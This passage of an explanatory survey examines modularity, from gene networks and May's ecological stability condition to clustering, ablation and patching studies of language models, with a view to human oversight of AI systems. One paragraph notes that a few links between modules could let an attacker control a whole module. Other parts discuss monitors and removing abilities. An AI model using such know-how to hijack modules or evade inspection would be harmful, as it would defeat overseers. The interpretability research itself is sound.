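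Cells can reduce retroactivity. Del Vecchio and colleagues analyse a common mechanism that attaches phosphate groups to proteins and removes them. When it sits between two parts, it can pass on the signal and shield the first part from the second. The two parts then behave almost independently, although they remain connected. This works partly because the mechanism's reactions are much faster than the changes in the signal, and separateness in Simon's building also depends on a difference in speed.

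Parts of a cell can also affect each other without a direct link. *Modular Composition of Gene Transcription Networks* lists competition for shared resources among the reasons a module's behaviour depends on its context. If the same enzyme breaks down two proteins, a surplus of one will slow the removal of the other. Pantoja-Hernández and Martínez-García (2015), in *Retroactivity in the Context of Modularly Structured Biomolecular Systems*, conclude that cells are only "quasi-modular".

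Having few connections between modules may also make a system easier to hijack, because an intruder has fewer signals to imitate. Some wasps and other insects induce plants to grow galls, elaborate structures that house their larvae, apparently by using a small number of chemical signals. The mechanism remains unclear, so this example is only suggestive. If a model had few links between modules, overseers could watch each one, but an attacker who found such a link might control a whole module through it.

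### May's condition

Ecologists have asked whether a community of many interacting species can be stable at all. Robert May answered this for random communities in *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972). Let $x_i$ be how far the population of species $i$ is from its equilibrium. Near the equilibrium,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}\,x_j$$

The first term means that each species would return to equilibrium by itself, at a rate of 1. The number $a_{ij}$ is the effect of species $j$ on species $i$. It is zero for most pairs, and differs from zero with probability $C$, which ecologists call the connectance. The nonzero effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the number of species $S$ is large, the community is almost certainly stable when

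$$\sigma\sqrt{SC} < 1$$

and almost certainly unstable when the left side exceeds 1. The product $SC$ is roughly the number of species that directly affect any given species. The random effects can reinforce a disturbance at a rate of up to about $\sigma\sqrt{SC}$, and the community is stable only if each species' own tendency to recover is stronger.

In a community of 250 species with a connectance of 0.1, about 25 others affect each species. If $\sigma = 0.15$, then $\sigma\sqrt{SC} = 0.75$ and the community is stable. If $\sigma = 0.25$, the value is 1.25 and small disturbances grow.

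One might expect that dividing the community into isolated blocks would make it more stable. But suppose the same number of links now lies entirely inside $B$ equal blocks. Each block has $S/B$ species, and its connectance has risen to $BC$, so

$$\frac{S}{B} \times BC = SC$$

Five blocks of 50 species have a connectance of 0.5 each, and about 25 others still affect each species. The threshold therefore stays the same, provided the blocks are large enough for the formula to apply.

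May thought that blocks could help in small communities, where the change from stable to unstable is gradual. He used earlier computer simulations of small random systems to compare two arrangements of 12 species. The chance of stability was essentially zero when links were scattered at random with a connectance of 15%, and 35% when they were gathered into three separate blocks of four species, each with a connectance of 45%. May concluded that communities with a given number and strength of interactions would do better if the interactions were arranged in blocks.

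In large communities, blocks matter more for how far a disturbance can spread. If one of five isolated blocks is unstable, the other 200 species are unaffected, whereas an instability in the undivided community can involve all 250. May's condition does not distinguish these cases, because it counts a system as unstable if any part of it is. For an overseer, they could correspond to a model with one faulty ability and a model that is unreliable throughout.

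### Compartments in food webs

In *Compartments revealed in food-web structure*, Krause, Frank and colleagues (2003) used a method from the study of social networks to search five detailed food webs for compartments, which are groups of species with many strong interactions inside the group and few, weak ones outside it. They found statistically significant compartments in three of the webs. The result depended on how detailed the data were, including whether they recorded the strength of each interaction. Simon's definition of near-decomposability also concerns strength, so a measure that treats all links as equal may miss it.

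In *Compartmentalization increases food-web persistence* (2011), Stouffer and Bascompte simulated population changes in food webs to test the effect of compartments. More compartmentalised webs kept more of their species in the long run, and their compartments limited the spread of extinctions. The benefit was greater in more complex webs. This is evidence for containment, but it comes from a model rather than living communities.

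*Modularity and stability in ecological communities* by Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016) returned to May's question of whether small disturbances die out. It extended the mathematics of random communities to two groups of species, with different densities of links within and between them. Modularity could stabilise or destabilise a community, depending on the other parameters, and any stabilising effect was moderate. Having most links between the groups could be strongly destabilising.

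Part of the reason is that interactions may have a nonzero average. Suppose there are two groups of 100 species, 20 others affect each species, and every effect equals the average of −0.1. Every population in the first group then rises by one unit, and every population in the second falls by one. If all the links run between the groups, each species in the first group receives a push of $20 \times (-0.1) \times (-1) = +2$. This outweighs its own recovery rate of 1, so the imbalance grows. If all the links lie inside the groups, the push is −2 and the imbalance disappears quickly.

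Modules of unequal size can be destabilising even in May's original setting, where the average effect is zero. Splitting the 250 species into isolated blocks of 175 and 75, with equal connectance and the same total number of links, raises the number of others affecting each species in the larger block from 25 to about 30. With $\sigma = 0.19$, the undivided community is stable because $\sigma\sqrt{SC} = 0.95$, but the value for the larger block is 1.04, above the stability limit of 1. Knowing that a system has modules is therefore not enough to predict whether it is stable.

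### Following a disturbance

Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues tested whether a modular network contains disturbances in *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations* (2017). They used springtails, tiny soil arthropods, which could move between connected habitats in a network. The researchers disturbed the population of one habitat and measured the effects on the others, both inside and outside its module. The modular structure protected populations in other modules.

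In a mathematical model of the same system, more modular networks supported a smaller total population when there was no disturbance. Even a small local disturbance was enough for the protection from modularity to make up for this. Whether modularity is worthwhile therefore depends on how often disturbances occur, and a developer who judged designs only by their performance under normal conditions would choose the less modular one.

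This experiment measures separateness by how much damage passes between modules. The researchers still had to decide where the modules were, but they did not have to infer from a diagram whether a link was weak enough to ignore. If a weak link had transmitted most of the damage, they could have seen the effect in the module on the other side.

### Applying the measures to neural networks

Each of these measures assumes something about links, disturbances and time that researchers have to supply for a neural network:

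| Measure | What could count as a link | What could count as a disturbance | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | A weight, or a correlation between two activations | None needed | None |
| Retroactivity | A route by which a later part affects an earlier one | Attaching or removing the later part | Steps of an agent's work, or of training |
| May's condition | The effect of a small change in one activation on another at the next step | A small change in activations | Repeated use of the same weights |
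| Spread of a disturbance | Any route that carries the damage | Ablating a module or changing its activations | One forward pass, or a whole task |

The obvious measure of link strength for computing Q is the size of a weight, but that size is partly arbitrary. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If an engineer multiplies such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes exactly the same function, but its Q usually changes. Correlations between activations avoid this problem, but two neurons can be correlated because they respond to the same input, even if neither affects the other.

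Retroactivity cannot occur within a single forward pass, because later layers have no effect on earlier ones. Reading an activation also doesn't use it up, so researchers can observe a network without loading it as the reporter gene loaded the oscillator. But an agent reads its own earlier output, so later parts can influence earlier ones at the next step. During training, attaching a new component changes the error signals that reach the layers before it. Competition for shared resources has a counterpart even in one forward pass, because an attention head divides a fixed total of attention among positions in the text. More attention to one position means less for the others, so a part that works correctly on a short document may fail on a long one.

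May's condition requires a state that the system should return to, and a language model has no obvious one. The model also needs to preserve some disturbances, such as a new fact in a prompt. Researchers would have to decide which changes should persist before using stability as a measure of safety.

Spread is easier to adapt to trained networks because researchers can ablate a proposed module and calculate a *coupling ratio*, the average damage to other functions divided by the damage to the module's own function. In an invented example, ablating a translation module lowers translation scores by 40 points and scores on other tasks by an average of 2 points. The coupling ratio is 0.05, which suggests that translation is nearly separate. A ratio near 1 would mean that the ablation harmed other functions about as much, on average, as translation.

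Like Q, this measure needs a comparison. Damage may fade with distance even in a chain of identical parts with no modules, so researchers should compare the proposed module with random groups of the same size, or test effects at equal distances inside and outside it. The choice of disturbance also matters. Removing a module shows what other parts lose without it, but an overseer may worry more about a module that still works and sends harmful signals. Other modules might cope well with a missing signal but still act on a false one.

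## Modules found in a network's connections

The most direct way to look for modules in a trained network is to treat it as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as links, and search for groups. This requires no test data and no theory of what the network does. Researchers have found groups this way in image classifiers and language models, but the groups are much less separate than the parts of Simon's building. A network's connections can also form clear groups that don't correspond to different functions.

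### Cutting a network into groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, linked neurons in neighbouring layers and set the strength of each link to the absolute value of the weight. They scored a division into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ by its *normalised cut*, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

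Here $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of the link ends in the group. Each term is therefore the share of a group's link ends that lead outside it, so a low n-cut means the groups are largely separate. In the earlier example of two triangles joined by one link, each triangle has seven link ends and one of them leads out, so the n-cut is $\tfrac{1}{7}+\tfrac{1}{7}\approx 0.29$.

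Nobody knows a fast way to find the division with the lowest n-cut, so researchers approximate it with *spectral clustering*:

1. Put the link strengths in a matrix $A$, and each neuron's total link strength on the diagonal of a matrix $D$.
2. Compute the $k$ eigenvectors of $D^{-1}(D-A)$ with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Give each neuron $k$ coordinates, one from each eigenvector.
4. Group neurons whose coordinates are close together, using a standard algorithm called k-means.

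Simon's building shows why this works. The matrix in step 2 also describes heat flowing through the network, if each neuron's heat capacity equals its total link strength. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are the temperature patterns that fade most slowly. In the two-room building, the slowest of the patterns that fade has one room warm and the other cold. Both cubicles in a room get the same coordinates, so k-means recovers the rooms.

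Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups. Their basic networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Before training, these networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, which means that about 86% of the link ends in an average group led outside it. Twelve equal groups chosen at random would score about 11, so the search finds slightly better groups than chance even in an untrained network.

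### Why the weights have to be shuffled

Trained networks were typically more clusterable than untrained ones. But training also changes the sizes of the weights, and pruning (removing the smallest weights) leaves a sparse network. As with Q, a search can find good divisions of a sparse random graph. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered every shuffled network. Shuffling keeps the same weights, so if the original has a lower n-cut than its shuffled versions, the reason must be how the weights are arranged.

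Results on this stricter test depended on the type of network. Basic networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, usually passed. Six large image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs were each more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. A mid-sized classifier called VGG, trained on small photographs, usually failed unless training combined dropout with pruning. Without pruning, it was no more clusterable than before training.

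The researchers also tested whether a task with separable parts produces separable networks. They trained networks to look at two images side by side and give the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. A network can do this by processing each image separately and combining the results at the end. For comparison, they trained other networks on pairs of images from the same class, where either image gives the answer. The addition networks were more clusterable than the comparison networks relative to their shuffled versions, but their n-cuts were no lower. This modestly supports a link between how decomposable a task is and how decomposable the trained network is.

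Shuffling evens out the neurons' total link strengths, unlike the random graphs used to calculate Q, which keep each node's total. A trained network might therefore differ from its shuffled versions because a few neurons have unusually large weights, even if it has no real groups.

### A map of GPT-2

The attention heads of a transformer all read from and write to the residual stream, so no single weight connects one head to another. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, instead measures how well the directions one component writes to match those a later component reads from. If $W$ is the writer's output matrix and $R$ is the reader's input matrix, the *coupling coefficient* is

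$$C=\frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is 0 if the reader ignores everything the writer sends. In the smallest GPT-2 model, released in 2019, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and randomly oriented components would have a $C$ of about 0.036 ($1/\sqrt{768}$).

A head can affect a later head by changing what the later head looks for, what it matches against, or what it copies. Counting these three effects separately gives 28,512 possible links among the model's 144 heads. About 47% of them are significantly stronger than chance, which is too many to pick out special connections. Wang therefore compares each possible link with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers, and keeps the 1,051 that stand out.

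These links join 133 of the 144 heads into one main component. The Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding divisions with high Q, splits this component into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a Q of 0.283. Each community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers.

The partition is fairly stable. Wang ran the search from ten random starting points. Nine runs produced five communities and one produced six, with Q between 0.264 and 0.285. Compared with the first run, the other nine scored an average of 0.84 and at least 0.67 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical partitions and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

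Heads from some known circuits also end up in the same community. *Induction heads* let a model continue a repeated passage by finding the previous occurrence of the current word and copying what came next. All five of GPT-2's main induction heads were in the same community in every run. If community membership were random, the chance of this in a single run would be about 1 in 440. *Name-mover heads* help complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" by copying the right name. Two of three were always in that community too, but the third never was, so the partition divides that circuit. Ablating the whole community removed most of the model's ability to copy repeated text, which is better evidence than the partition itself that these heads work together.

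The Q score of 0.283 is weak evidence of separate modules. A random graph with 133 nodes and the same number of links (717) would typically score about 0.27, by the formula that Guimerà and colleagues derived. This comparison is rough because it ignores the strengths of the links and the order of the layers. If each community's share of the total link strength is in proportion to its size, a Q of 0.283 also means that about half of that strength crosses between communities, which makes the network very different from Simon's building.

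The communities also cover only attention heads. Wang maps the connections of GPT-2's 36,864 MLP neurons too, but leaves these neurons out of the partition. The modules may not stay small in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community with most of the main induction heads contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so inspecting the "induction module" would require an overseer to inspect almost half of the model's heads.

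### Modules based on shared activity

Two other studies of language models group components by what they do, without using the connections between them. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025), the components are whole weight matrices, such as the one that produces an attention layer's queries. The study covers Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion weights.

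The researchers had ChatGPT label which of 53 cognitive skills the questions in 174 datasets required. They then pruned each model separately for each dataset and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They combined the labels with these measurements to give each matrix a skill profile, and linked two matrices strongly if their profiles were similar. A link therefore doesn't mean that one matrix sends anything to the other.

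The resulting communities had distinct mixtures of skills, but when the researchers grouped the skills by the matrices they shared, the groups did not match categories from cognitive science such as memory or language. The adjusted Rand index stayed between −0.05 and 0.08. Most matrices also had links spread across several communities.

Bhandari and colleagues used a training experiment to test whether the communities were useful. If a community specialises in certain skills, retraining only its matrices should improve those skills efficiently. But this did no better than retraining a random set of similar matrices, and retraining all the matrices worked best. The communities describe statistical differences between matrices, but a developer could not use them to find the parts that matter for a skill.

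Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, worked with individual neurons in three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Their algorithm sorts neurons and input texts into matching groups at the same time, so that each group of neurons is especially active on its own group of texts. It maximises

$$\mathcal{L}=\xi\times B$$

where $\xi$ is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own group, and $B$ rewards groups of similar size. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to whichever group raises $\mathcal{L}$ most, then does the same with the texts, and repeats until nothing moves.

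With ten groups in the largest model, the algorithm scored 25.2 million on this objective, compared with 16.9 million for the best standard clustering method. That advantage is unsurprising, because the standard methods weren't designed to maximise $\mathcal{L}$. In a more informative test, a simple classifier used only the average activity of each group to predict the category of new texts, such as mathematics or translation. With 15 groups, it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 79.1% with groups from the best standard method.

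The modules are "decoupled" partly by definition, since the algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group. Like a search for high Q, it will also return groups when the data has none. Even where the groups are real, neurons that are active on the same texts may not interact, and a neuron assigned to the programming group may still affect answers about medicine.

### Whether structure implies function

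In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) controlled the structure of a network and measured how its function changed. They connected two groups of 100 neurons and showed each group a different handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were even or both odd, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the other only one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd.

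If a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the groups exists, then

$$Q=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

so Q ranges from 0, when every connection exists, to almost 0.5. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- They retrained a small output layer to see which digit each group could identify.
- They searched for the 5% of weights that best identified a given digit, and counted how many lay in each group.
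- They checked how much a group's activity depended on its own digit and how much on the other.

Specialisation began to rise on the first and third measures only when Q exceeded 0.49, which means that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between the groups were present in each direction. On the second measure, it rose substantially only when Q exceeded about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, the groups had little or no specialisation, although 82% of the connections between them were missing.

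One explanation is that the task needed so little communication between the groups. A hundred connections can carry far more than one bit, so even a narrow link may have let each group process both digits. Béna and Goodman suggest varying how much information the groups need to exchange. Until someone does, we can't treat 0.49 as a general threshold. But the experiment shows that a network can have a moderately high Q and almost no functional separation.

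*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) tested groups of neurons that formed without such constraints. The researchers clustered the neurons in image classifiers, split the clusters by layer, and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A piece counted as important if ablating it reduced accuracy more than ablating the random groups did. In every type of network tested this way, an unusually large number of pieces were important. On average, though, ablating pieces found from the weights did more damage than ablating random groups in VGG-16, but slightly less in ResNet-18.

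Hod and colleagues also generated images that activated a whole cluster as strongly as possible. If one image can activate all the neurons in a cluster, those neurons probably respond to related features. Many clusters passed this test, but few were specific to one category of object, such as cats. Researchers can therefore use the clusters to decide where to look, though the typical cluster may not be a working part.

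The modules found also depend on how function is defined. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 249 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They grouped the neurons in each layer once by their responses to inputs and again by their effects on outputs, and the two groupings had little in common. An overseer who found the neurons that respond to medical questions would not necessarily have found the ones that determine the medical advice.

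The same study gives a reason to doubt the earlier results on dropout. Dropout greatly increased Q, apparently because it made neurons near-copies of one another, which protects the network when some are switched off. Lange and colleagues note that this redundancy may also explain why dropout made the weights more clusterable. These measures count a group of redundant copies as a module, although the group does not have a separate job in the ordinary sense.

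### Measuring information instead of weights

In 2022, the AI Safety Camp team objected that scores such as Q and the n-cut measure a network's architecture instead of what matters, the information its parts exchange. For example, a neuron might have large incoming weights but such a negative bias (a constant added to its input) that it never activates. The neuron then has no influence, but a graph that leaves out biases still counts all its links at full strength.

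An obvious alternative is mutual information, the number of bits that two parts $B$ and $C$ have in common:

$$I(B:C)=\sum_{b,c}P(b,c)\,\log_2\frac{P(b,c)}{P(b)\,P(c)}$$

But mutual information, like correlation, can be high between parts that do not communicate. The team imagined a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a photograph. Even if a separate module does each count, the counts are correlated because ducks cast shadows.

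Subtracting the information that both parts share with the input does not solve the problem, because every activation is a function of the input and so the subtraction always leaves zero. Suppose $B$ factorises a large number and $C$ uses the factors. The number already determines its factors, so by this calculation $B$ provides no information to $C$, even though $C$ depends on $B$ to compute the factors.

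The team's proposal was to intervene. A researcher overrides $B$ with values drawn from its usual range, regardless of the input, and records how $C$ responds. One way to write the resulting measure is

$$I(B\to C)=\sum_{b,c}P(b)\,P(c\mid do(b))\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid do(b))}{\sum_{b'}P(b')\,P(c\mid do(b'))}$$

where $do(b)$ means that the researcher has set $B$ to $b$. Suppose the input is a coin flip that $B$ and $C$ each copy directly. Their mutual information is one bit, but overriding $B$ leaves $C$ unchanged, so the new measure is correctly zero. If $C$ copies $B$ instead, both measures give one bit.

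In this form, the measure can still miss an influence. Suppose $C$ indicates whether $B$ matches the coin. Overriding $B$ changes $C$ half the time, but $C$ is equally likely to indicate a match whichever value the researcher chose for $B$, so the formula gives zero. Measuring the response separately for each input would reveal the full bit, but would take many more runs. The measure also gives rare signals little weight because it is an average. A warning that passes from $B$ to $C$ on one input in 10,000 carries only about 0.0015 bits.

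The team suggested turning this into a modularity score by finding the division into two groups that exchange the least information and comparing that amount with the average over all divisions. A layer of 64 neurons has about 9 billion billion such divisions, so researchers would have to sample them or search with a measure that is faster to compute. The team had not settled which values to give $B$, how to treat groups that span several layers, or how to correct for small groups, which send little information because of their size. It also doubted whether neurons were the right units, and had tried the measure only on a thought experiment with coins.

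The measures differ in what they count as a link, and each can mislead in its own way:

| Measure | What counts as a link | Baseline | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised cut | The size of a weight | Untrained networks, and the same weights shuffled | Low for small networks; clustering is less stable in large ones | Ignores biases and activity; a tiny detached group can give a score near zero |
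| Communication map | A match between what one component writes and another reads | Random orientations, and similar pairs in the same model | 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card | Shows possible communication, which the model may not use; random graphs can have a similar Q |
| Module communities | Similar skill profiles | Cognitive categories, and retraining random matrices | Pruning the model once for each of 174 datasets | Linked matrices may never interact; another model chose the skill labels |
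| Decoupled function modules | High activity on the same texts | Standard clustering methods | Running the model on many texts, then a repeated search | The method forces groups not to overlap |
| Similarity of neurons | Similar responses to inputs, or similar effects on outputs | Untrained networks | Comparing every pair of neurons in a layer | The two versions give different groups; redundant copies look like modules |
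| Interventional information | A change in one part after a researcher overrides another | Average exchange over all divisions | Many runs per division, and too many divisions to try them all | Can miss influences that depend on the input, and gives rare signals little weight |

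## What happens when parts of a network are disabled

A network's connections show which parts could affect each other. To find out which ones do, researchers disable some neurons and test what the network can still do. Two studies from August 2026 did this with language models and seem to disagree. One found that language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning depended on largely different neurons. The other found no neurons that specialised in an academic subject, although different languages had nearly separate sets of neurons.

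### Finding the neurons a task depends on

The direct test is *activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on two versions of a problem, such as "The keys on the table" (which should continue with "are") and "The key on the table" (with "is"), then copies one neuron's activation from one run into the other and measures how much the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every neuron, and the largest model in these studies has about 2.5 million neurons in its MLP blocks.

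*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $z_i^{\text{alt}}$ are neuron $i$'s activations on the original and alternative problems, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original's correct answer to the alternative's. The derivative is the change in $m$ per unit of activation, and one backward pass computes it for every neuron. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the derivative is 0.4, its attribution is 0.6. A neuron whose activation differs between the two words but doesn't influence the verb has an attribution of zero.

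The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the activation. Suppose a later neuron stays off until $z$ reaches 1 and then adds $z - 1$ to $m$. If $z$ is 0 on the alternative problem and 3 on the original, the derivative at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but copying the activation from the original problem would raise $m$ by 2. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two kinds of failure that make attribution patching overlook important components. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change. For one robot-control model in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the estimates had almost no correlation with activation patching results ($r = 0.089$).

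Scoring neurons one at a time also misses interactions. Zhang and Wang show that patching two components together adds a term that depends on both. For example, if either of two neurons is enough to produce "are", changing one does nothing, but changing both changes the answer. Near-decomposability is a claim about such interactions, so researchers can use attribution patching to choose which neurons to test, but they still have to ablate them.

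### Four kinds of task in large models

Researchers can record the results in a *damage matrix*. Each row is a part they disabled, each column is an ability they tested, and each entry is the resulting loss. If the parts are separate, the large entries lie on the diagonal or in blocks along it, as they do in Simon's matrix for the building. The coupling ratio is then the average entry outside the blocks divided by the average entry inside them.

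Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, built such a matrix for 46 tasks in four domains, which they chose because each relies on a different network in the human brain:

- Language, such as matching a verb to its subject (8 tasks)
- Formal reasoning, which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code (20 tasks)
- Physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats (9 tasks)
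- Social reasoning, such as what someone believes or feels (9 tasks)

They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). For each task, they used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

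Both figures are well above the roughly 0.05% overlap expected between two random sets of this size. But even within a domain, an overlap of 12.9% means that each task typically shares only about 23% of its selected neurons with another task. A domain here is therefore a group of partly overlapping sets, so an overseer could not simply list the neurons of "the social module".

For the ablation test, Han and colleagues selected neurons using one task and measured accuracy on another. They replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values on the alternative version of the problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The coupling ratio is therefore about 0.10, with a range of 0.08 to 0.16 across individual models.

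The average hides large differences between domains:

| Domain whose neurons were ablated | Loss in the same domain (points) | Loss in other domains (points) | Coupling ratio | Loss in this domain from ablating others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 0.09 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 0.26 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 3.7 |

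Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs and dominates the headline coupling ratio. Weighting each domain equally raises the ratio to about 0.13. The evidence of separateness is weakest for social reasoning, the domain that an overseer worried about manipulation might care about most. The difference between the losses inside and outside that domain was not statistically significant, and ablating other domains' neurons damaged social reasoning almost half as much as ablating its own.

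### Whether the domains reflect more than wording

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, so a model might group them by vocabulary. Han and colleagues tested this by running the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2 model, which can represent word meanings but can't do most of the reasoning tasks. It answered both versions of a problem correctly 77% of the time for language tasks, but at most 9% of the time in the other three domains, where guessing would give 25%. It usually gave the same answer to both versions. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times as high as across them, but only 1.6 times as high without the language tasks. In the large models, the ratio was 3.5 to 5.9 with all four domains included.

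This makes it unlikely that the tasks alone produce the pattern. However, GPT-2 is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models, so the comparison can't show whether separateness comes with ability or with size.

The researchers also tried to recover the four domains from the wording of the prompts. Grouping tasks by neuron overlap matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. The best of four measures of similarity in meaning, based on a model that represents whole sentences, reached 0.39. After controlling for that measure, tasks in the same domain still overlapped more than tasks in different domains, but only by 0.14 standard deviations. Controlling for the three cruder measures instead left a difference of 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations. Meaning therefore accounts for some of the grouping, and shared formats may account for more, since seven of the nine physical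 reasoning tasks use the same prompt template.

One example suggests that language neurons and physical reasoning neurons have different functions. Han and colleagues asked a model how a hot car would affect a rubber band left inside. When they disabled the top 5% of language neurons, the physics in the answer stayed correct but grammatical errors appeared. When they disabled the same share of physical reasoning neurons, the answer was still grammatical but its conclusions were wrong.

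### Subjects and languages in smaller models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, examined 939,008 neurons in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how active each neuron was on texts from four domains, and calculated each domain's share of the total:

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

where $M_{d,n}$ is the average size of neuron $n$'s activation on domain $d$. A neuron with no preference among four domains has a share of 25% for each, and they called a neuron selective if one domain's share was above 60%.

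The study applied this method to two sets of domains. For academic subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), no neuron was selective. Yet a simple classifier using the model's activations could identify the subject with over 85% accuracy. A monitor could therefore detect which subject a model is working on even though the model has no separate part for it. This weighs against the claim that overseers need internal decomposability, at least when they only need to read information from the model rather than remove an ability.

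For English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons were selective. Armstrong and colleagues then took the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each language or for code. These sets overlapped by at most 0.3%, compared with about 1% for random sets of that size. The method makes a small overlap likely, because a neuron with a high share for Chinese must have low shares for the others. The sets for academic subjects overlapped by at most 1.6%, but disabling them did not have clearly separate effects, so a small overlap is poor evidence that sets of neurons have separate functions.

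To measure those effects, the researchers set the selected neurons to zero and subtracted the damage caused by disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons. For languages and code, they measured damage in nats, a logarithmic unit of prediction error. Disabling a domain's own neurons increased its error by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 nats, depending on the model. An increase of 3.37 nats typically divides the probability the model gives the correct next piece of text by about 29. The average effect on other domains was between −0.060 and 0.006 nats, so the coupling ratio is at most about 0.03 in absolute value.

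Armstrong and colleagues state that disabling a subject's neurons damaged that subject, on average, at most 2.4 times as much as it damaged other subjects, which implies a coupling ratio of at least 0.42. However, the ranges they report don't fit that limit. Disabling a subject's neurons lowered its own accuracy by an average of 0.121 to 0.181, and accuracy on other subjects by an average of 0.031 to 0.076. If both ranges are correct, the model with the 0.031 average has a coupling ratio of at most 0.26. The subjects may therefore be somewhat more separate than the study's conclusion suggests.

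A further test showed that the languages and code were less separate from other abilities than their damage matrix implied. The researchers had the models solve 150 school mathematics problems written in English:

| Neurons disabled | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
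| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| Spanish | 32.0% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Disabling the code neurons lowered scores by 16 to 24 percentage points more than disabling random neurons. This effect is too large and consistent to be chance, though with only 150 problems, differences of a few points could be. It also matches the results from the larger models, in which arithmetic and code tasks shared many neurons.

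A damage matrix covers only the abilities that someone chose to test. The matrix of languages and code has no column for mathematics, so the code neurons look like a separate module. A developer who removed them to stop a model from writing malware would also damage its arithmetic, and the matrix would not show that damage.

### How separate is separate?

In Simon's building, the links between rooms have about 1% to 2% of the strength of the links inside them. The studies compare with this as follows:

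| System | Coupling ratio |
|---|---|
| Simon's building | 0.01–0.02 |
| Language tasks against reasoning tasks (Han and colleagues) | 0.02 |
| Languages and code (Armstrong and colleagues) | At most 0.03 |
| All four domains (Han and colleagues) | 0.10 |
| Social reasoning (Han and colleagues) | 0.25 |
| Academic subjects (Armstrong and colleagues) | At least 0.42, by the stated limit |

Languages and grammar come close to Simon's example, while the kinds of reasoning are considerably more entangled. The numbers are only roughly comparable, because Simon's are for individual links, while an ablation measures all the direct and indirect effects of a part together. The ablation figures are more useful to an overseer in that respect, because the indirect effects matter too.

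Subtracting the effect of random damage also makes a network's modules look more separate. Suppose disabling a module lowers performance on its own function by 30 points and on others by 12, while disabling random neurons lowers performance on every function by 10. The subtraction reduces the coupling ratio from 0.40 (12/30) to 0.10 (2/20). Armstrong and colleagues made this adjustment, but the figures from Han and colleagues don't include it.

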